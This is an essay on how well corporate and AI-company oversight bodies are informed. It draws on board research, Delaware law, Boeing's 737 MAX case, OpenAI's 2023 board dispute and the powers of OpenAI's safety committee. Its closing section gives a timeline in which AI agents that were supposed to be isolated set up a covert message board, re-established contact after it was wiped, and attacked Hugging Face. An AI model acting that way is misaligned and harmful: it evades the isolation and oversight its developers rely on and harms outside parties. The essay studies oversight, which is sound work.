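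When executives bought shares in their companies, they beat the market by 12.1% on average over the next 180 trading days. Independent directors at the same companies earned only about two percentage points less. Both groups also did better than the market when they sold before bad news or around a correction of the company's accounts. This counts against the idea that outside directors are generally uninformed about their companies.

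The gap between executives and directors was wider in the worst-governed companies, where executives beat the market by 21%, and disappeared in the best-governed ones. So directors were furthest behind where shareholders most needed them. Members of the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, earned an extra 1.89 percentage points at the longest horizon. This fits the idea that regular work with detailed records makes a director better informed, but doesn't prove it.

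Profitable trading also requires only rough knowledge. A director who senses a good quarter ahead can buy shares without knowing about any particular contract, whereas a member of a safety committee may need to know about one run of one test. The study covers only directors who traded, about half in a given year, and they may have been better informed than the rest.

Another approach is to test whether companies perform better after adding outside directors. Companies in trouble may add outsiders to reassure investors, so a simple comparison would mislead. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided most of this problem by studying companies that had to appoint more outside directors under American rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Performance improved where outsiders could easily get information about the company and worsened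 where that information was hard to get.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) give the size of these effects in an early draft, and the published figures may differ. They studied 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. They estimated how hard each company was to understand from the number of stock analysts following it, the error in the analysts' earnings forecasts and how much the forecasts differed from one another. At companies that were hard to understand, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of outside directors was associated with a return on assets 2.2 percentage points lower. At companies that were easy to understand, the same increase was associated with a return 1.6 points higher. The average effect across all companies was about zero, which may explain why earlier studies had found so little.

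The number of analysts who follow a company is only an indirect measure of what its directors know. A company that analysts find hard to understand might brief its board very well. Still, the result fits the theory that a better-motivated but worse-informed decision-maker can do harm. Duchin and colleagues also find that companies with more severe information problems had fewer outside directors to begin with.

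How hard it is for outside directors to get information can change, though. In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014) studied the same wave of American rules and found that at companies forced to make their boards more independent, the gap between what insiders and investors knew tended to shrink, and managers disclosed more to some extent. This challenges Adams and Ferreira's prediction that a chief executive will tell a tougher board less. It is reasonable to guess that the directors learned more too, but the study measured what companies disclosed to the market and didn't observe what directors were told.

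Boivie and colleagues (2016) are more pessimistic. In *Are Boards Designed to Fail?*, a review of research on boards, they argue that large, complex companies produce more information than part-time directors can process. Directors have other jobs, meet only occasionally and defer to one another. A bigger board may have more expertise, but its members find it harder to share what they know. Boivie and colleagues therefore doubt that such boards can monitor management continuously. If they are right, sending directors more documents could make the problem worse, and directors would do better to concentrate on a few important decisions. A veto body with a narrow remit already does this to some extent.

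Directors can also learn from people outside the company. *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards* argues that a central position in the network of shared directorships gives directors more information, which helps them monitor better. This seems plausible for ordinary business problems, because a director may have seen the same problem elsewhere. But contacts at other firms would be less likely to know about an unpublished safety test.

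### What Delaware law lets directors ask for

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, like many large American companies. Three rules in Delaware law affect how much directors try to find out.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers and employees. It also protects reliance on outside experts, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within their competence. Directors couldn't work without some such rule, because nobody can personally check every figure in a large company. But because a director who believes management's report is usually protected, she has little legal reason to investigate further. Asking around may even be slightly risky, since she loses the protection if she learns that the report is unreliable.

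Section 220(d) gives a director the right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to her position. If the company refuses, she can go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that her purpose is improper. This right is strong, but it covers only existing records, so she can't use it to demand new tests. It is also most useful to a director who already suspects something, and a trustee who only appoints directors can't invoke it.

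Under the third rule, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, and must then pay attention to those reports. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Shareholders who sue under it have to show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness, and for two decades they nearly always lost.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one of these cases go ahead. Blue Bell Creameries made almost only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria bacteria in some of its products killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had received worrying test results and inspection reports in the preceding years. The board's minutes contained no sign that the directors heard about them, though the directors did hear some favourable news about food safety. The board had no food-safety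 committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring management to report on it.

Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had to comply with food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court held that this wasn't enough, because managers' compliance with the regulations didn't show that the board had tried to oversee food safety, which was "mission critical" for an ice cream company. The ruling requires boards to try to build a reporting system but lets them decide its design. A board could probably meet this requirement with regular safety reports that management writes.

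### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing is the closest case to an AI safety body's problem. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. In both accidents, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Many pilots hadn't known MCAS existed.

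Before suing Boeing's directors, shareholders used their inspection rights to obtain internal records, so their complaint could describe the board's agendas, minutes and emails in detail. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery ruled that the case against the directors could proceed. At that stage a judge has to accept the complaint's factual allegations as true, and the parties later settled, so no trial tested the account that follows.

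Before the first 737 MAX crash, senior management told Boeing's board a good deal about the plane as a business, including its production and its competition with Airbus. No board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk, but mostly financial risk. Safety was not regularly on the board's agenda, and management had no standing obligation to report on it.

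Boeing had internal groups that reviewed safety, and employees could raise concerns with their managers. The complaint alleges that managers knew about the danger of relying on one sensor, and that staff had warned about safety and production pressure. But these channels led only to management, and the board had no channel for hearing from employees directly. The directors seem never to have decided to ignore the warnings, because the warnings didn't reach them.

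After the Lion Air crash, the directors knew that something might be badly wrong. They still relied mainly on the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, for information, and he assured them that the aircraft was safe. Newspapers soon reported that Boeing had failed to tell airlines and pilots about MCAS, and Muilenburg told the directors that the accusation of withholding information was false. The board held its first call about the crash more than three weeks afterward, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors considered their own investigation but postponed it while the official ones continued. The second crash happened the following month. In April the board set up a committee to review how Boeing designed and built its aircraft, and later that year it created a permanent safety committee.

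Zurn found two failures in these allegations. The board had made no good-faith effort to set up safety oversight before the first crash, and it had ignored an obvious warning afterwards. She also gave weight to public statements by the lead director, David Calhoun, that the board had responded quickly. If those statements were false, as the complaint alleged, they suggested that the directors knew what they should have done. Under the settlement, the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

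Boeing's directors always had the legal right to inspect the company's records. Before the first crash, this right was of little use because they apparently didn't know there was anything to look for. After the crash they had good reason to look, but they accepted Muilenburg's account instead. Better information rights might have helped them before the crash but would hardly have helped after it.

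A better-informed board might still have missed the sensor problem. The Federal Aviation Administration, which employs its own engineers, had approved the aircraft partly on the basis of incomplete information from Boeing. A board safety committee that got its reports from the same managers might have received the same reassurance. A committee that heard directly from worried engineers would have had a better chance, though it would still have had to pick out the sensor problem from many other complaints.

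### From profits to catastrophic risk

Some of these results don't carry over to a body that judges catastrophic risk. The 92% passage rate in China doesn't, because those directors were outvoted minorities, while a veto body can stop a proposal by itself. The losses that Duchin and colleagues found may not carry over either, because the study measured profits, and a safety committee that lowers profits by delaying a dangerous model may be doing its job well. But the losses arose because outsiders who don't understand a company make worse decisions about it, and that probably does carry over.

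AI safety almost certainly belongs at the high end of the scale that Duchin and colleagues used, where outsiders find it hardest to get information. A commercial director can check what management says against sales, audited accounts, analysts' forecasts and the share price. If she approves a bad investment, she will usually find out within a few years. A safety committee has much less to check management's claims against. Because its mistakes may do no visible harm for years, it could also wrongly conclude that its judgement was good.

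Outside directors and managers also want roughly the same thing, since both gain when the company prospers. A safety body exists for cases where commercial interest and safety conflict, so management has more reason to withhold information from it than from an ordinary board. Ravina and Sapienza found that directors know nearly as much as executives, but this finding covers matters on which most managers are happy to keep directors informed, so it is probably too optimistic for a safety body.

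In China, directors' dissent worked mainly because it was public. Share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average around the announcement, banks lent less, and the securities regulator almost always investigated. Dissent rarely stopped a proposal, so Jiang and colleagues regard it chiefly as a way to inform investors, banks and the regulator. OpenAI's SSC works in confidence, so an objection by one of its members alerts nobody outside. The SSC therefore depends much more on its formal veto, and on having enough information to use it.

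The legal duty may also be weaker for AI. Blue Bell and Boeing operated under detailed safety regulation, and the *Caremark* duty mostly concerns obeying the law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. A court might treat a catastrophic AI risk as mission critical, especially now that California's SB 53 holds developers to their published safety plans. But if no legal requirement covers a danger, directors could argue that it is a business risk like Citigroup's, and it is unclear how a Delaware judge would respond.

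## What did OpenAI's board say it was not told before November 2023?

In 2023 OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, which neither the SSC nor the LTBT can do today. Its directors still complained that they couldn't find out what the company was doing. The public knows their side mainly from one director, Helen Toner, who gave most of her account in interviews. Witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI have since confirmed parts of her account under oath, but their testimony also showed that some of these witnesses had checked little of the evidence.

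### The board's powers and its complaint

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a business that could pay investors a limited return, and the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors' duty was to the mission of AI that benefits humanity, and investors had no board seats.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Sam Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Four votes were enough to remove a chief executive or a director without anyone else's consent.

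On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. The board announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example. People outside OpenAI could see no obvious cause. The business was growing fast, and Fortune (2023) reported the next day that Altman had just been the main speaker at the company's first developer conference.

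### What Toner said the board wasn't told

Toner gave her first detailed list in May 2024, on the TED AI Show podcast. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes a transcript. She wasn't under oath, and she said there were examples she couldn't share.

Former director Helen Toner said on a podcast that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without informing the board in advance, and that the directors learned about it on Twitter. OpenAI did not deny this in its published reply. The lapse looks worse now than it did then, since hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to become so popular. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner took the episode as a sign of how fast AI companies make decisions under competitive pressure. But even if nobody meant to hide anything, a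 board can't refuse a launch that it only hears about afterwards.

In 2021 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund to invest in young AI companies. Toner said Altman never told the board that he owned the fund, even though he constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the board got its first hint of this in the summer of 2023, when a director overheard someone discussing the fund at a dinner party.

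Altman's ownership of the fund is the best documented of Toner's claims. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of Altman, notes in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that Axios had already reported the ownership and that Altman later gave it up. The dispute is over its significance. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that Altman earned no fees or profits from it. If so, his claim to have no financial interest may have been roughly true, but the directors still needed to know about the fund to decide for themselves whether he counted as independent.

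Toner also said that Altman had, on multiple occasions, given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She said this made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well the processes worked or what to change. Of her claims, this one matters most for a safety body, but it is also among the hardest to check because she gave no dates and named no process.

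**Approvals by the joint safety board.** Hagey's reporting may describe some of the same incidents. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before release. In the winter of 2022, according to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned this during a six-hour meeting with OpenAI's directors, and one director heard about it from an employee in the hallway on the way out.

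This account is journalism rather than testimony, but it shows the directors learning things in two ways. Toner caught the first problem by asking for a document to support a particular claim, which any director can do. That method could not have caught the second problem, because there was no claim to check.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar problem under oath in a video deposition for the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

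If Murati is right, the false statement went to an executive and not to the directors. It could still have misled the board, because Murati could have repeated it in good faith to a director who bypassed Altman and asked her about the safety review.

Sutskever had written about what seems to be the same incident, involving a model called GPT-4 Turbo. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, he said that he had got the story from Murati and believed it, and that he never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati and Sutskever have both testified about the incident, but only Murati had first-hand knowledge of it.

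In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a research paper that seemed critical of OpenAI and kinder to its competitor Anthropic. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Altman evidently wasn't the only one who had considered removing her. Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought publishing such an article as a director was "not far from obviously inappropriate", that he had discussed her departure with Altman, and that at one point he expressed support for it. Sutskever's answers don't settle whether Altman misrepresented other directors' views in the process.

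OpenAI staff had made similar complaints years earlier. After the 2019 investment deal with Microsoft, some members of Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI concluded that Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them, according to a summary of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, 2026). The book draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff.

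### How the board came to learn more

By the autumn of 2023 the directors had been trying for a while to set up better processes between themselves and Altman. Then, mostly in October, two executives told them things they "hadn't felt comfortable sharing before", as Toner put it. The executives said they couldn't trust Altman, that he was creating a toxic atmosphere, and that he was the wrong person to lead the company and wouldn't change. They also sent screenshots and other documents.

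Toner didn't name the two on the podcast, but the sworn testimony points to Sutskever and Murati. In video testimony at the trial, Toner said that one starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight, and said there was no single cause.

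Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been talking to the three outside directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo that opened with the accusation that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. He said most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

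The New Yorker investigated the affair in April 2026 and put the material at about seventy pages. Sutskever also wrote a second memo, about Brockman, which may account for the difference. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of that investigation, says the memos also accused Altman of deceiving executives and directors about safety protocols, and that Toner and McCauley took them as confirmation of concerns they already had. Toner said on the podcast that Altman could always explain away any single incident. Doing so was much harder with a file that documented many incidents.

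Until then, the directors had learned about the company mainly from Altman, whom Toner called the board's "main conduit". Sutskever was also a director and ran much of the company's research, but he testified that he hadn't interacted often with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings. They learned the rest from Twitter, at a dinner party and through a chance meeting in a hallway. They got the memo because one unhappy executive happened to be a director and another had kept screenshots. The same facts could easily have failed to reach a slightly different board, or one that staff had no formal way to contact.

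The memo also had weaknesses. Sutskever, who wrote it, wanted the directors to dismiss Altman and had checked very little of it. For example, he repeated a story from Murati about why Altman had left an earlier job. Murati had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He said in the deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation.

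The directors could do little to investigate further. They were sure that Altman would do everything he could to stop them if he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. To check the memo properly, they would have had to question people who worked for Altman, any of whom might have told him. So the board relied on the memo's account instead of Altman's, at least for the incidents it couldn't document.

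### How Altman and OpenAI replied

At the trial in May 2026, Altman rejected testimony that depicted him as dishonest, telling Musk's lawyer under oath, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He had reacted differently in a tense call with the directors just after they dismissed him, according to people who were on it. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker's account, in which the board pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception and he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall saying this, and the remark could be an admission or just exasperation.

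At the trial, Musk, who owns a competing AI company, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding purpose. The jury could decide that claim without deciding whether Altman had misled his directors.

OpenAI's main answer is an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The new board commissioned it soon after Altman's return, and two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw it. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, with these conclusions:

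- A breakdown in trust between the former board and Altman led to the dismissal.
- The board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal.
- Worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products did not drive the decision. Nor did the speed of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The directors believed the dismissal would ease problems within management and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
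- They had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

OpenAI has not released the WilmerHale report. According to The Decoder's summary, Toner and McCauley complained in the Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI had not explained how it concluded that the dismissal was unnecessary and had not shared the report inside or outside the company. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale found the claims about safety processes false, found them true but not serious enough, or never examined them.

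Taylor, who by then chaired the board, said in a statement to the podcast that he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He repeated WilmerHale's finding that the old board's decision to remove Altman was not based on concerns about safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to outsiders. He added that over 95% of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the old board's resignation. Taylor and Summers also rejected the former directors' claims in a separate reply in the Economist. They wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

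In his statement to the podcast, Taylor did not address Toner's examples about ChatGPT, the fund and the safety processes. The experience he and Summers had with Altman is relevant, but it dates from after the crisis, when Altman had strong reason to be open with the people reviewing his conduct.

WilmerHale's finding about safety is more important, and it may not refute Toner, though readers often think it does. Toner complained that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety processes. A board can reach that conclusion without believing that any particular product is dangerous, and if its information about safety is unreliable, it may be unable to judge whether one is. But the finding does count against a popular story that the directors had discovered an alarming model and tried to stop it, which none of the testimony supports.

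The main point still in dispute is intent. It is fairly well established that the board didn't know about the launch of ChatGPT or the ownership of the fund, but haste or carelessness could explain both. False statements about safety approvals would be harder to excuse. Murati has sworn that one was made to her, and Hagey has reported that another was made to the board. The public has not seen the joint safety board's records from 2022 and 2023, which would presumably show which models and features it approved, or OpenAI's minutes, which might show what Altman told the directors.

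### Why the dismissal didn't last

By November 2023, the directors believed they knew enough to act, and they used their strongest power by firing Altman. Within four days, they had agreed to take him back.

The board first made Murati interim chief executive. She quickly began working to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever signed too. Altman returned under a new board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Altman later regained his.

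The participants explain the staff's support for Altman differently. In an interview reported in Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), Altman said the support wasn't about him in particular and credited a group of people who shared a mission. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction.

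Toner thinks staff heard they had only two options: Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing, or the end of the company. Some were about to make a lot of money from a planned sale of shares, and others cared about their colleagues and their work. She also said many were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Fear of him and fear for the company would both have been reasons to sign the letter, so it can't show how many employees believed he had been honest with the board, which most of them had no way of knowing.

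The board had a long file of accusations against Altman but published only one vague sentence. Employees had to weigh that sentence against their own knowledge of the chief executive and the risk that the company seemed about to collapse. The board said so little partly because of how the directors had got their information. They had promised their sources some protection, or at least owed it to them, and they couldn't prepare staff or investors for the decision without alerting Altman. The company's lawyers weren't necessarily on the directors' side either. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported Toner's claim that a company lawyer tried to pressure her after the dismissal, which she regarded as an intimidation tactic.

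The directors had discussed removing Altman for weeks and could have used that time to draft a convincing explanation. Sutskever thought the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. He also recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. She may have been right about the nonprofit's legal purpose, but her answer was a poor way to win over employees, and better information would not have fixed that.

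### How much the case proves

The case supports the claim that a board with full legal power can lack basic facts about its company. The directors could dismiss anyone, but they didn't know about a product launch or who owned a fund that carried the company's name. They probably also had the right under Delaware law to inspect the company's records, but, as at Boeing, that right is of little use to directors who don't know what to look for.

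One fair objection is that a more experienced board would have known much more. It could have required a list of planned launches before every meeting, or asked each director to declare outside interests in writing. Toner's request for proof of the GPT-4 approvals shows that ordinary questions sometimes worked. The case therefore can't show how much the directors would have missed if they had used their powers well. Experience wouldn't have helped much with inaccurate answers, though, since a board can't demand proof of everything.

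The problem may also have been mostly Altman. Toner said that managers at his first company had twice asked its board to fire him, and that he had been fired from his next job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, denies that Altman was fired and says he only had to choose between running it and running OpenAI. If Altman is unusually uncandid, boards with more open chief executives have less to worry about, and the case is weaker evidence about veto bodies in general.

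Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) summarises an interview Toner gave to the Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026. Asked whether she would vote to dismiss Altman again, she answered "of course", and said the directors had known it would be painful. She said her position on whether he can be trusted was clear, but added that we are in a bad way if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She therefore wants different structures that involve more people and perspectives. This is a better argument for an information right than any of the disputed incidents, because directors can't know in advance whether a chief executive will be candid, and may rely on that person for years before they find out.

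The reversal of the chief executive's dismissal is a weaker guide to what would happen after a veto. The dismissal threatened the jobs and wealth of almost everyone at OpenAI, whereas refusing a change to a safety policy leaves the existing rules in place and would rarely provoke a revolt on that scale. A veto body could therefore probably sustain a refusal with less evidence than OpenAI's directors needed. It would still have to explain the refusal to people who had heard management's side first, which would be difficult if its best evidence was a set of screenshots it couldn't show to anyone.

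## What can the oversight bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic see today?

The oversight bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic now receive a fair amount of information, but company staff write most of it, and the bodies could insist on only part of it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, yet they learned some basic facts about their company from Twitter and at a dinner party. OpenAI has since replaced most of that board and given safety oversight to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The best public guide to what the SSC can see is the memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it needed the state not to object to its restructuring. The equivalent terms for Anthropic are spread across its charter, its safety policy and the prospectus for its public share sale.

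### OpenAI's memorandum with California

Clause 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum contains the SSC's approval right over safety and security, but the details are in a resolution of the nonprofit's board from 15 September 2024, which sets out the committee's authority, and a contract between the nonprofit and the business. OpenAI has to send the contract and any material amendment to the attorney general. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had published neither the resolution nor the contract as of September 2026. Either could contain a right to demand records or question staff, so any judgement about what the SSC may see is provisional.

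Clause 9 requires the approval right to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. OpenAI had announced in 2024 that senior management would brief the committee on evaluations for major releases. This suggests that the veto carried over from a system in which management briefed the committee.

Clause 10 deals most directly with information. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the business. He may attend every meeting of the business's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives everything that board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about AI safety and security.

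This is a real information right, because management can't send the directors a safety paper and leave Kolter off the list. But he gets only what the directors get, so if management leaves a failed test out of their papers, it will be missing from his too. If clause 10 had applied in the winter of 2022, the chair could have attended the directors' six-hour meeting and still not learned of Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, because nobody mentioned it. By Helen Toner's account, the directors got no notice of ChatGPT's launch, so he would have got none either. Clause 10 also sets no deadline, so if the directors see a paper the night before a vote, he does too.

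The other members of the SSC have a stronger legal right than Kolter to inspect the business's records. When OpenAI reorganised the SSC as an independent committee in September 2024, its members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo (who had voted to dismiss Altman the year before), the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. All four were still directors of the nonprofit in early September 2026, and everyone on that board except Kolter was also a director of the business. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman could therefore use a Delaware director's right to inspect the business's records. Kolter, who has the fewest formal ties to the business, couldn't, because he is only an observer on its board. He could ask a colleague to inspect them, or the nonprofit could use its inspection rights as a shareholder.

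Clause 11 lets the SSC require "mitigation measures", including a halt to a release. More testing may not count as mitigation, but the committee can halt a release and make further tests a condition of lifting the halt. Those tests can produce evidence that nobody had before, whereas a director's inspection right covers only existing records. OpenAI must also tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority, which makes it harder to weaken the committee quietly.

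On paper, clause 13 could be the most useful of the four. The business must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the personnel and resources it reasonably requires for its mission. The clause mentions advanced research, AI models and the business's employees. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, and the business can't end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent. A generous reading would let the SSC borrow a team of evaluators and have them test an unreleased model.

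But the right belongs to the nonprofit as a whole, so if the business refused a request, the SSC would need the nonprofit board's support. In early September 2026, nine of that board's ten directors also sat on the business's board, including Altman. Any access to advanced research has to preserve the value of the company's intellectual property, so the business could dispute requests on that ground. An employee on loan still works for management and presumably hopes for a career there afterwards. Not For Private Gain reports that the detailed agreement isn't public and that little is known about what the business has provided under it.

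The memorandum gives the attorney general a much stronger information right. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to certain big changes, such as a change of control of the business. Under clause 20, the notice doesn't count as filed until it includes all material facts. He can ask for more information, must receive it promptly, and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum gives the SSC no comparable right when management proposes to release a model. The SSC isn't guaranteed a minimum notice period, for example, and a paper from management still counts if it omits a material fact. The drafters evidently knew how to write such a right. They may have included one for the SSC in the unpublished contract, or perhaps nobody asked for it.

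Not For Private Gain regards clause 8 as the most important concession. It requires the business's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. If directors follow the clause, it solves the problem of their motives, but it doesn't give them any more information.

### What the SSC has done with its powers

The public record of the SSC's work is short. In his May 2026 testimony, Kolter described the two formally requested delays and the other times that requests for data had held up a model. He said the committee had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain finds this encouraging but notes the lack of details about when or why the committee stepped in.

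The lack of pushback might mean that management respects the committee, or that the requests were easy to meet, since a short wait for more data is much less disruptive than a refusal. It is hard to tell without knowing which models were involved or how long they were delayed.

The delays over data suggest that the first set of papers often lacked something the members wanted, and that the members noticed. The Israeli boards asked for further information on 8% of issues. The SSC may well ask more often, but outsiders can't calculate its rate without knowing how many releases it has reviewed. The SSC made these requests before a final review, when management wanted something from the committee and had a reason to answer quickly.

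Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it didn't. He described the business as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the nonprofit's oversight role. That may be reading too much into his answer, since a body can oversee research without doing any, and Taylor wasn't asked about oversight in that exchange.

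His description does fit the nonprofit's hiring, though. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. Most of the hires it has announced work on giving away money. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its grants on AI resilience, for example. As of September 2026, the nonprofit had no chief executive, and there was no public sign of anyone employed to help the SSC. The committee may be borrowing people under clause 13 without announcing it. If so, OpenAI could easily have reassured its critics by saying so.

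Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and would serve on the SSC. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

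Christiano's appointment should help with the problem, described earlier, that a committee can only use its leverage on things it knows to ask about. His statement describes how training agents to earn as much reward as possible could lead them to undermine human control and cover their tracks. Someone with that worry will want to know about training environments and what the monitors missed, not just see a table of test scores. But he is one more part-time director, and he gave no details of what staff or access he would have. He also wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his presence on the committee isn't evidence that it is well informed.

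Christiano may also fill an empty seat. Clause 14 requires at least one director besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring, or by late October 2026. Just before Christiano's announcement, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI hadn't named anyone. Christiano mentioned only the nonprofit's board, which suggests he could be that director, but he didn't say so.

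The annual report that clause 17 requires from the business should be another source of information. The first one was due soon but had not appeared as of September 2026. Not For Private Gain says the report should cover how the SSC learned of safety incidents, what it did about them and what resources it has. But the business writes the report, and clause 17 only requires the report to demonstrate progress towards the company's mission, so OpenAI could probably comply without covering any of these topics.

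### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models is the best available test of these arrangements. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence of events from OpenAI's own reports, an outside investigation and press coverage:

- **12 May.** AI agents that are supposed to be isolated from one another begin exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI notices this in May but doesn't understand its significance.
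- **27 June.** Staff looking into suspicious agent activity trace it to an evaluation. They advise that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- **4 July.** Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it, which wipes the message board as a side effect. Three days later the agents find another way to communicate.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations.
- **Mid-July.** The agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend. Hugging Face discloses the attack on 16 July, and only after that does OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible.
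- **21 July.** OpenAI discloses its role and announces that the SSC will oversee its investigation.

The last entry is the first public evidence that the SSC was involved. The committee may have heard about the message board in May, or not until July.

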